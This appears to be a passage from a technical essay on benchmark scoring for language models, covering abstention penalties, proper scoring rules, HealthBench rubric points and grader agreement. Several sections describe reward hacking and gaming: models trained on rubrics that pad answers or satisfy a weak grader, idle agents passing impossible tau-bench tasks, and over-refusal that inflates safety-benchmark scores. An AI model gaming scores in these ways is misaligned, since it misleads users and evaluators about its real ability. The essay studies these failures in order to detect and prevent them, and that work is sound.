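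In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, the penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. The confidence needed to justify answering rises from 9% to 99% over this range, but the models' abstention rates barely changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, only 12% to 62% of a model's decisions matched what its stated confidence implied. Explicitly telling the models to use this confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

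The models may be able to do the arithmetic but fail to apply it while answering a question. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 a scoring rule under which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing was always the best choice, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of a set of hard science questions. When the researchers posed the same bet without a question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. With a penalty of 8, asking for the answer, the confidence and the decision in separate steps raised the average score on the science questions from −3.5 to −1.3, which is still worse than refusing them all.

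The reward for abstaining seems to affect models more than the penalty does. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini different payoffs and asked for its best guess whenever it abstained. These guesses let them count the errors it had avoided and the right answers it had withheld. The thresholds in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Errors avoided by abstaining | Right answers given |
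|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

The threshold rises from almost zero to almost 100% between the second row and the third, but the share of errors avoided rises by only seven percentage points. A reward of 40 points for abstaining had a much larger effect. The model still gave 68% of the right answers it could have given, although each earned 39 points less than abstaining.

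*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far, which applied the rule from the *Nature* article to twelve versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, all twelve scored below zero. Moon then added one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain", and average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. But with this line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

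The added line also raised the average score at the 75% threshold to just above zero, because the models now answered very few questions. On a benchmark with a single stated penalty, a developer could get this gain without making the model better at taking the penalty into account. Moon therefore recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

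Confidence may still play a part in abstention despite these results. The four models tested in *Nature* did respond to the threshold, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict which questions each of four models declined. A model can decline the questions it is least sure of without responding to how high the threshold is. Moon's models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and in three model families the larger version responded more when told its probability of being right. It is still unclear whether the current leading models follow stated penalties well.

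Researchers quickly adopted open rubrics in 2026, but mostly to study models rather than to rank them. AA-Omniscience uses a partly open rubric, telling models that abstaining is better than answering incorrectly but not how much better.

Designers also have to choose which thresholds to state. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating a threshold at least makes the scoring unambiguous, and that testing a range of thresholds can show whether a model adapts. But to report a single score on a leaderboard, designers still have to decide how much each threshold counts. When models state probabilities instead, the scoring formula sets those weights.

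### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a model gives an answer and states a probability q that it is right. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Scoring q by its distance from a, with lower scores being better, encourages exaggeration. A model that is 70% sure averages 0.42 if it states 70%, and a better 0.30 if it states 100%.

A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because a model gets its best average score by stating the probability it believes. The two best-known examples are

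Brier score = (q − a)²

Logarithmic score = −ln q if the answer is right, −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong

Lower is again better. If the true probability of being right is p, the average Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model controls only q, and the first term on the right is smallest when q equals p. A model that is 70% sure now averages 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%. The average logarithmic score is also lowest when q equals p.

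Each of these scores combines the results of every possible threshold. Imagine that a user accepts the model's answer whenever q is above a threshold t. Accepting a wrong answer costs t, and rejecting a right one costs 1 − t. This is the familiar penalty of L = t/(1 − t), rescaled so that the two costs add up to 1. If the answer is wrong, the user pays t at every threshold below q. If the answer is right, the user pays 1 − t at every threshold above q. When each threshold has a weight w(t), the total costs are

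wrong answer: ∫₀^q t w(t) dt

right answer: ∫_q^1 (1 − t) w(t) dt

With a constant weight of 2, these integrals equal q² and (1 − q)², which is the Brier score. With a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), they equal −ln(1 − q) and −ln q, which is the logarithmic score. Moon credits Schervish's 1989 work with the general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores.

Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those above 90% get only a tenth of the weight, which may be too little for medical or legal questions. The logarithmic score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. A designer could choose a weighting for a particular use, for example by putting all the weight between 80% and 99%. Any two probabilities below 80% would then get the same score, as would any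 two above 99%.

### Confident mistakes

The two weightings lead to very different scores for a wrong answer given with high confidence.

| Stated probability | Brier weight at this threshold | Logarithmic weight at this threshold | Brier score if wrong | Logarithmic score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 2 | 101 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 10,001 | 1.00 | 9.2 |

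Raising the stated confidence in a wrong answer from 99% to 99.99% adds only 0.02 to its Brier score but doubles its logarithmic score. At 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite.

Two models could each get 990 of 1,000 questions right, with one stating 99% confidence every time, which matches its record, and the other stating 99.99%. Their average Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.0099 and 0.0100, but their average logarithmic scores are 0.056 and 0.092. The ten wrong answers account for nearly all of the second model's logarithmic score.

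The logarithmic score exposes this kind of overconfidence better, which matters if people act on a 99.99% claim without checking it. But it also makes the average depend on very few questions. A single wrong answer stated at 100% makes the average infinite, however good the other 999 answers are. Designers can prevent this by limiting stated probabilities to, say, 99.9%, but that limit is another scoring choice because it sets the maximum penalty for an error.

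Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key wrongly rejects 1% of right answers, a model that is certain and correct does best on average by stating 99%. A model that states 99.99% gets a logarithmic score of 9.2 for each of the key's mistakes. A benchmark therefore needs a very accurate key to compare models at extreme confidence levels using the logarithmic score.

### Good probabilities and good answers

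A score based only on stated probabilities does not reward right answers. A model that always answers wrongly and states a 0% probability of being right gets a perfect Brier score. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about calibration error, which Humanity's Last Exam reports alongside accuracy. They add that in many applications, withholding a doubtful answer is better than giving it with a low probability, since some users ignore such warnings.

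Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, also doesn't measure whether the stated confidence helps users tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of the questions can get a calibration error of zero by stating 60% for every answer. The Brier score does reward that distinction. The same model would get 0.24 for stating 60% every time, and could improve its score toward zero by stating higher probabilities for the answers that turn out to be right.

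Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved the problem of deliberately wrong answers by combining correctness with the Brier score in a reward for reinforcement learning. In their method, called RLCR, the model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a probability. Its reward, where higher is better, is

a − (q − a)²

A right answer given with 100% confidence scores 1, a wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, and a wrong answer given with 100% confidence scores −1. If the model states its true probability of being right, p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

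The reward is also directly connected to open rubrics. A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one loses q², which is what the model would get by taking a test at every threshold t, answering whenever q exceeds t, and combining the results with the same equal weighting as in the Brier score. RLCR thus trains a model on all penalties at once, without asking it to follow any one of them.

If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score in the reward, the model would gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer, stated at 0%, whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right. For example, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scoring rules can avoid this problem if correctness has enough weight.

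They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. For comparison, they trained another copy rewarding only correctness. They also tested both copies on six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
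|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the training questions, but accuracy was about one percentage point lower. On the other datasets, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the original error, to 0.21. That is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

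The results for mathematics were similar. Calibration error on the mathematics tests was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 72.9%). However, a separate classifier trained to predict whether the answers were right also reached 0.10. RLCR's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar questions, where its error was 0.25, compared with 0.27 and 0.33 for the classifiers.

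The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-only model the same instruction, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose to 0.09 when they removed the instruction.

Later attempts with other training methods had mixed results. Moon used example answers to train OLMo 3, another small open model, to state better probabilities. Two of the three training runs produced a model that stated 29% for almost every answer. The same method worked better on a Qwen model, which learned to state 14 different probabilities.

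Moon also trained OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds directly, using examples at 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold not used in training, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, the model mostly answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should, but the behavior remained fragile. At a threshold of 75%, asking the model to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered to 93%.

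### Applying the threshold outside the model

A model that states good probabilities does not need to follow a penalty, because a user or a benchmark can collect the probabilities once and apply any threshold afterwards. Wang and colleagues tried this with the models that had ignored the stated penalties. Applying the threshold afterwards improved the scores of all ten on Humanity's Last Exam, but none rose above zero, because the models' probabilities were far too high.

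The probabilities therefore often need correcting first. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, took the probability it assigned to "true", and adjusted that probability using graded answers. With the adjusted probabilities, the share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The stated thresholds had not produced this kind of response. At the 50% threshold, all twelve models also scored higher than when they decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line.

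The correction did not always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the models answered too often. At a threshold of 75%, they scored below zero again. Applying the threshold outside the model guarantees that the model answers less as the penalty rises, but the reliability of its answers still depends on the probabilities used.

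## Points in expert rubrics

Benchmarks with long answers often use rubrics whose criteria add points for what a good answer contains and subtract points for mistakes. They do this because a long answer can be right in some parts and wrong in others, so a single probability of being right can't describe it the way it can a short factual answer. For example, a reply to someone who describes chest pain can name the right condition but leave out a warning sign and recommend the wrong drug.

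The best-known example is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents an independent version of the test. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. A later test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations with clinicians.

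*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never zero. A positive criterion might ask whether the reply advises seeing a doctor, and a negative one whether it lists a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. A language model decides separately for each criterion whether the reply meets it. A reply meets a negative criterion by making the mistake. The score for one conversation is

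(points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

HealthBench averages these scores over all conversations and clips only the average to between 0 and 100%. A single conversation can score below zero.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth 5 points each and deducts 10 points for one piece of dangerous advice.

| Answer | Points earned | Points deducted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, meets all ten criteria, gives the dangerous advice | 50 | 10 | 80% |
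| Short, meets seven criteria, safe | 35 | 0 | 70% |

The dangerous answer scores higher. The two would tie if the penalty were 15 points, and the safe answer would score higher with any larger penalty. HealthBench's scale stops at 10, so a physician could not reverse the order by raising the penalty on this criterion, but could do so by lowering the values of the others. If the ten criteria were worth 3 points each, the dangerous answer would score 20/30, or 67%, and the safe one would still score 70%. In general, a mistake outweighs k extra criteria worth w points each only if its penalty is larger than kw.

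Dividing by the total positive points also makes the effect of a mistake vary between conversations. A 10-point penalty lowers the score by 20 percentage points if the positive criteria add up to 50, but by only 10 if they add up to 100. The same dangerous advice therefore lowers a model's average less in conversations where physicians wrote a longer list of things to include.

Other ways of normalising give very different scores for the same answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, rescored HealthBench by awarding points for each mistake avoided and adding those points to the denominator. The answers in the example would then score 83% and 75%, and an empty reply would score 17%. A small model that scored 21% under HealthBench's own rule scored 47% under the new rule.

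### Why long answers score well

An extra sentence may meet another positive criterion, and it lowers the score only if it makes a mistake that a physician listed in advance. Other false statements don't affect the score. If a sentence has a 10% chance of earning 5 points and a 2% chance of losing 10, it gains 0.5 points and loses 0.2 on average, so adding it raises the expected score by 0.3 points.

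HealthBench's weighting strengthens this incentive. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify the benchmark's criteria and found that 76% of the weight goes to things an answer should include and only 23% to checks for errors or unwanted content.

OpenAI introduced a correction for length with HealthBench Professional. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula as

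adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

where s is the score of one answer as a fraction and ℓ is its length in characters, without the model's reasoning. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer answers lose points, and shorter ones gain them. The constant c depends on the test. The rates for the two full tests come from Artificial Analysis, and the one for HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset, from the KMed report.

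| Test | Change per 500 characters | Change for an answer of 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 points | −12.0 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 points | −15.7 points |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 points | −5.9 points |

The correction can change which model leads. The next table takes the adjusted scores and approximate mean lengths from the KMed report and uses the formula to calculate the scores before adjustment.

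| Test | Model | Mean length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | KMed-31B | 4,100 | about 42 | 25.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,700 | about 39 | 41.2 |
| HealthBench Professional | KMed-31B | 4,400 | about 50 | 43.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,100 | about 62 | 59.1 |

On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B goes from about 3 points ahead to 16 points behind.

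The adjustment still leaves a reward for thoroughness. A criterion worth 5 of 50 points adds 10 percentage points to an answer's score, so meeting it offsets the penalty for up to 1,700 extra characters on HealthBench and 3,400 on HealthBench Professional. The adjustment also depends only on length, so it treats dangerous advice the same as padding. If the long answer in the example has 4,000 characters and the safe one 2,000, the HealthBench adjustment lowers the long answer from 80% to 68%, below the safe one's 70%. But if the first answer fits everything, including its dangerous advice, into 2,000 characters, it keeps its 80%.

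Because of the bonus for brevity, a one-word reply that meets no positive or negative criteria would get about 12% on HealthBench and 16% on HealthBench Hard. The 16% is more than half of KMed-31B's adjusted score on HealthBench Hard.

### Scores below zero

Some benchmarks raise negative scores to zero for each answer, rather than only for the average. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that summarise clinical evidence, does this and deliberately sets large penalties. It deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation and awards 5 for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. One fabricated citation lowers an otherwise perfect 11-point answer to 5 points, or 45%.

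But an answer that has earned only those 5 points is at zero after one fabrication, so a second doesn't lower its score. Clipping also makes risky answers more attractive. An answer with equal chances of scoring 60% and −60% averages zero, the same as saying nothing. Clipping negative scores to zero raises that average to 30%.

*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture, including one about an expression of thanks that literally means "may God whiten your face". Native speakers write the positive criteria before they see any model's answer. After reading each answer, they add a penalty for every error it introduced. The score is the net points divided by the positive total, as in HealthBench. The researchers kept negative scores because they consider a wrong answer with added fabrications misleading, and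 so worse than an unhelpful one.

All four models scored below zero on at least one question. GPT-5.6's worst result was −44.8%, on a question about traditional footwear. The last column below shows what the averages would be if the benchmark counted negative question scores as zero. It is calculated from the published scores on the hardest questions.

| Model | Average | Questions below zero | Average with clipping |
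|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 53.1% | 2 | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6% | 3 | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7% | 1 | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 4 | about 45% |

Clipping would put GPT-5.6 first by hiding how bad its three worst answers were. Pooling all points instead of averaging over questions also puts it first, with 54.3% to Kimi K3's 52.9%. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, however, describe the ranking as unchanged. With so few questions, the standard errors are about 6 points for GPT-5.6 and 4 for Kimi K3, so neither ranking of the two models is well established.

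Writing penalties after reading the answers catches errors that nobody predicted. But the rubrics then differ between models, and a scorer who looks harder for mistakes in one model's answers will lower that model's score. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues have not yet measured how well their scorers agree.

*WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, deducts points when an answer fails a criterion. An answer gains 6 points for passing the main safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, a difference of 11, while a formatting failure loses it 1. These weights are meant to prevent a dangerous but well-formatted answer from scoring well, though they only make that unlikely. A gate that failed any answer not meeting the safety criterion would rule it out.

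### How well graders agree

All these calculations assume that the grader correctly identifies which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI compared the judgments of GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, with those of physicians and found a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would score badly. GPT-4.1's judgments matched physicians' about as often as physicians' matched each other's, and both rates ranged from 55% to 75%.

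Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 60,896 of the physicians' judgements. Physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed modestly more often than chance would predict.

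Differences in how strict physicians are explain little of this disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 82% was specific to the individual case. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Conversations with missing context or ambiguous wording had more than twice the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

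Disagreements over criteria add up to large differences in points. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, pairs of physicians graded one answer to each of 78 cases. They agreed on 76% of the criteria, but their scores for the same answer differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the two answers in the worked example. Random differences largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a grader's consistent preference for long answers would not.

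### Where the point values come from

Graders who agree about what an answer contains may still disagree about how much each part should count. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench for having physicians assign points without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. *GAPS* generates its own rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes their medical basis easier to check, but someone still has to decide how many points a piece of evidence is worth.

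In *BankerToolBench*, investment bankers label each criterion as nice to have (1 point), minor (3), major (5) or critical (10), and reviewers check that failing a critical criterion would make the work unacceptable to a client. The labels make the points easier to interpret, but the average task has 150 criteria, so even a critical one is a small part of the total. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, met just over half of the criteria but met every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks.

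The number of criteria acts as a hidden weight, just as the number of questions does. Splitting a 5-point criterion into two worth 5 points each makes that part of the answer count double. PaperBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers. It reduces the effect of splitting by arranging each rubric as a tree, with large requirements divided into smaller ones. The grader judges only the smallest requirements, and each larger requirement's score is the weighted average of its parts.

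A small requirement's share of the total is the product of the shares along its branch. If a branch has 40% of the weight and four equal parts, each part is worth 10% of the total. Splitting one part into two equal halves makes each half worth 5% and leaves everything else unchanged. The tree structure does not show whether 40% is the right weight for the branch.

The points experts assign to rubric criteria may not match how essential other experts consider those criteria. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) took 60 human-written rubrics for office and programming tasks and asked a panel of five whether each criterion was essential. In 12 rubrics, the panel's ratings did not differ between criteria. In the other 48, the average rank correlation between points and ratings was 0.195. The correlation was negative in 10 of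 those 48, meaning that less essential criteria tended to carry more points. On average, an answer could fail one essential criterion and still keep up to 95% of the score.

However, GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, so a mismatch could also mean that the model misjudged the task. In a short rubric, a weak correlation can also easily be negative by chance. The result is a better reason to check point values with a second group of human experts than to conclude that a fifth of rubrics are the wrong way round.

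Aich and colleagues also moved points from essential to inessential criteria without changing any wording. Only one of 17 general measures of rubric quality changed as a result, and it was the only one that takes the weights into account. Reviewers who read criteria for clarity and relevance could also miss badly chosen points.

The exact weights given to criteria may matter less than their order. *Not All Criteria Matter* derived weights by comparing criteria in pairs, and tested different ratios between the weights of more and less important criteria. When two additional models made the comparisons, every ratio of 2 or more gave better results than equal weights on all four benchmarks tested, and ratios above 2 performed about equally well.

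Model rankings can be even more robust. The ranking in *BankerToolBench* barely changed when all criteria carried equal points. The test has about 15,000 criteria and compares models of quite different strength, and both favour a stable ranking.

Bankers who compared finished work without knowing which model had produced it also mostly agreed with the scores. Leaving out ties, they preferred the higher-scoring work in 98% of comparisons between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, whose scores were far apart, and in 76% between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were closer. On formatting alone, which the bankers had deliberately given few points, agreement for the closer pair was 52%, about the same as chance.

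### Training against a rubric

These checks used models with no training on the rubrics. When a rubric becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, the model can learn any easy way to collect points.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions with weighted rubrics. One language model graded the answers during training. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but did not influence the training.

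A model trained with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, learned to satisfy the grader instead of the criteria. At regular intervals during training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. On medical questions, the share of these credits that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The most common error was to give full credit when an answer met only one part of a multi-part criterion. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

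A better grader could not make up for what the rubrics left out. On medical questions, three strong models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answer on 78%. The table shows their average ratings, from 1 to 7, for these prompts and for HealthBench, which was not used in training.

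| Quality | Medical prompts, before → after | HealthBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The rubrics used for training gave 90% of their weight to criteria about what to include. After training, the model met 43% of those criteria, up from 28%, but its share of the criteria met about errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. Its average answer to the medical prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

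On HealthBench, the trained model's score rose from 21.2% to 30.8% while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. HealthBench's length adjustment, applied to these averages, lowers the scores to 20.8% and 22.2%, which removes about six sevenths of the gain. The remaining gain of 1.4 points is much closer to the small decline in the overall ratings.

The ratings favour the original model's style, though, because the judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A doctor might give the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once, and they describe the link between the rubrics' balance and the decline in quality as a correlation.

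They suggest adding penalties or changing the weights, but tested neither. All the points in their training rubrics were positive, even for criteria about avoiding errors, so a false claim could at most forfeit points. Negative points might have helped with errors the rubrics named. Penalties written after reading each answer, as in the Saudi benchmark, would cover more errors, but having people write them for the many thousands of answers in a training run would be very expensive.

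Training a model to recover missing points can also make some answers much worse. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a healthcare model, found that omissions accounted for most of the points its starting model lost on HealthBench. A round of training on examples that corrected these omissions raised the score from 50% to 60% on HealthBench Professional and from 22% to 33% on HealthBench Hard. But on the conversations where the model got worse, scores fell by 25 and 51 points respectively. The developers discarded that version despite its higher average. They then removed template-like text from the examples, shortened the training, and reached 63% and 37%.

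Training on rubrics can also improve work, at least for models that start out very weak. *BankerToolBench* reports that training two small Qwen models on 80 of its tasks raised their scores on the other 20 by factors of up to 13 and 5. The models used their tools more, and an inspection of their work found no clear sign that they were exploiting the grader. But the reward and the final score came from the same grader and the same kind of rubric, so a decline in qualities that the rubrics omit could have gone unnoticed. In a separate comparison with bankers, the grader passed 19% of the criteria that the bankers had judged unmet.

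*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which a second, stronger grader from a different model family scores answers to a separate set of questions every 20 training steps. A growing gap between the two graders' scores indicates that the model is learning the training grader's preferences. But if both graders use the same rubric, the test can't detect the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found with their better grader. Detecting that problem requires judging the whole answer without the list of points.

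## Exploiting the scoring rule and improving at the task

A model that pads its medical answers is exploiting the scoring rule, because it gains points without giving better advice. Other gains are harder to classify. A tester can change the scoring weights, the penalty for wrong answers, or the tasks, one at a time, and compare the old and new versions of the model after each change. A gain in ability should usually survive these changes, but some real gains disappear too, so the tester also needs to work out which change removed the gain and why.

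### Changing the weights, the penalty and the tasks

Suppose a benchmark gives coding 40% of the weight and three other categories 20% each. A model scores 50 in every category. Its developer concentrates on coding, and the new version scores 70 there but 46 in each of the others. The combined score rises from 50 to 55.6. With equal weights it would rise only to 52, and it would fall if coding had less than a sixth of the weight.

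The gain is not necessarily an exploit. If the new version also scores about 70 on previously unused coding tasks, the developer has built a better coding model that is slightly worse at everything else, and the weights only determine whether that counts as progress overall. If it scores 50 on those tasks, it has learned the benchmark's particular tasks rather than become better at coding, and its combined score on fresh tasks would be 47.6, lower than the old version's.

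Exploiting the scoring rule is harder to distinguish from improving at the task when a model learns to abstain. Suppose the old version answers all 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong, for a score of −20 with a penalty of L = 1 per wrong answer. The developer trains two new versions. Version X abstains on 70 questions, regardless of whether it would have answered them correctly, and gets 12 right and 18 wrong, for a score of −6. Version Y abstains on 50 questions, 45 of which it would have answered wrongly, and gets 35 right and 15 wrong, for a score of 20.

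Without the penalty, the three versions score 40, 12 and 35, so both gains become losses. But Y, unlike X, has learned to tell which answers are probably right. A fairer comparison would let each version use the answering policy that scores best under each penalty, including answering every question or none.

| Penalty L | Old version | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
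| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X never beats the old version, so its gain came entirely from the scoring rule. Y is better at every penalty between about 0.1 and 2.3, which is a real improvement even though it has no more factual knowledge.

X may still be the better product, because it gives users 18 wrong answers instead of 60. Its gain is an exploit if the designers say their benchmark measures knowledge, but an improvement if they say it measures how often a model misleads people. The test therefore does not work for a benchmark whose designers have not said what it measures.

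### Points for doing nothing

Fresh tasks reveal memorized answers but not a defect in the scoring rule, because the same rule applies to the new tasks. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, had such a defect. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognize this and refuse.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty-response agent also passed 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that sent spam passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

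Some later models also scored below the idle agent. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% of them, but GPT-5 at medium effort passed 30%, and at least half of the models scored below the idle agent's 38%.

These models may still have been more useful than an agent that does nothing, which would pass 19 tasks on a 50-task test if it scored 38%. An agent that passed 5 of those 19 tasks and 12 of the other 31 would score only 34%, although it can change a booking and the idle agent can't. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would make this difference obvious, with pass rates of 26% and 39% for the working agent and 100% and 0% for the idle one. The geometric mean of the two rates is 32% for the working agent and zero for the idle one.

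The idle agent would score about 38% again on a new set of airline tasks with the same share of impossible requests. Changing the weights would reveal the problem, because the agent's score drops to zero if only the possible requests count. A designer could also require the agent to tell the customer when a request is against the rules.

Such defects are common. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven of them, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task, and in seven, an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, without completing any tasks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, left the correct results in the chip's memory, where a submitted program could read them. These findings do not show how much the leading models actually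 gained from such defects. A designer can find the simplest defects before publication by checking whether an agent that does nothing passes any tasks.

### Refusing everything

If a safety test contains only harmful requests and its score is the share that a model refuses, a model can score 100% by refusing everything.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured how much a developer could gain this way. Their automated researchers are agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each proposes a training method, trains a small model for about 30 minutes, receives a score and tries again.

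In one experiment, three teams of these agents trained a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help. Each team's score came from a single benchmark. A gate rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the methods closed on two of the benchmarks, starting from the untrained model's score.

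| Benchmark | Methods the gate accepted | Methods the gate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.1% | 95.2% |

In the worst case, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the gate required at least 58%.

The accepted methods also generalized poorly. On three refusal benchmarks that a team had not used, its best method changed the average score by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents had learned to reduce the problem only as one benchmark measured it. In the main experiments, the score was instead the geometric mean of the gaps closed on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures studied, including deception and flattery, the top method then also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

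#### Why the study needed more gates

Chen and colleagues also ran the agents on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and asked them to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. A plain geometric mean would have been zero whenever a single one of the ten failed to improve. They therefore used

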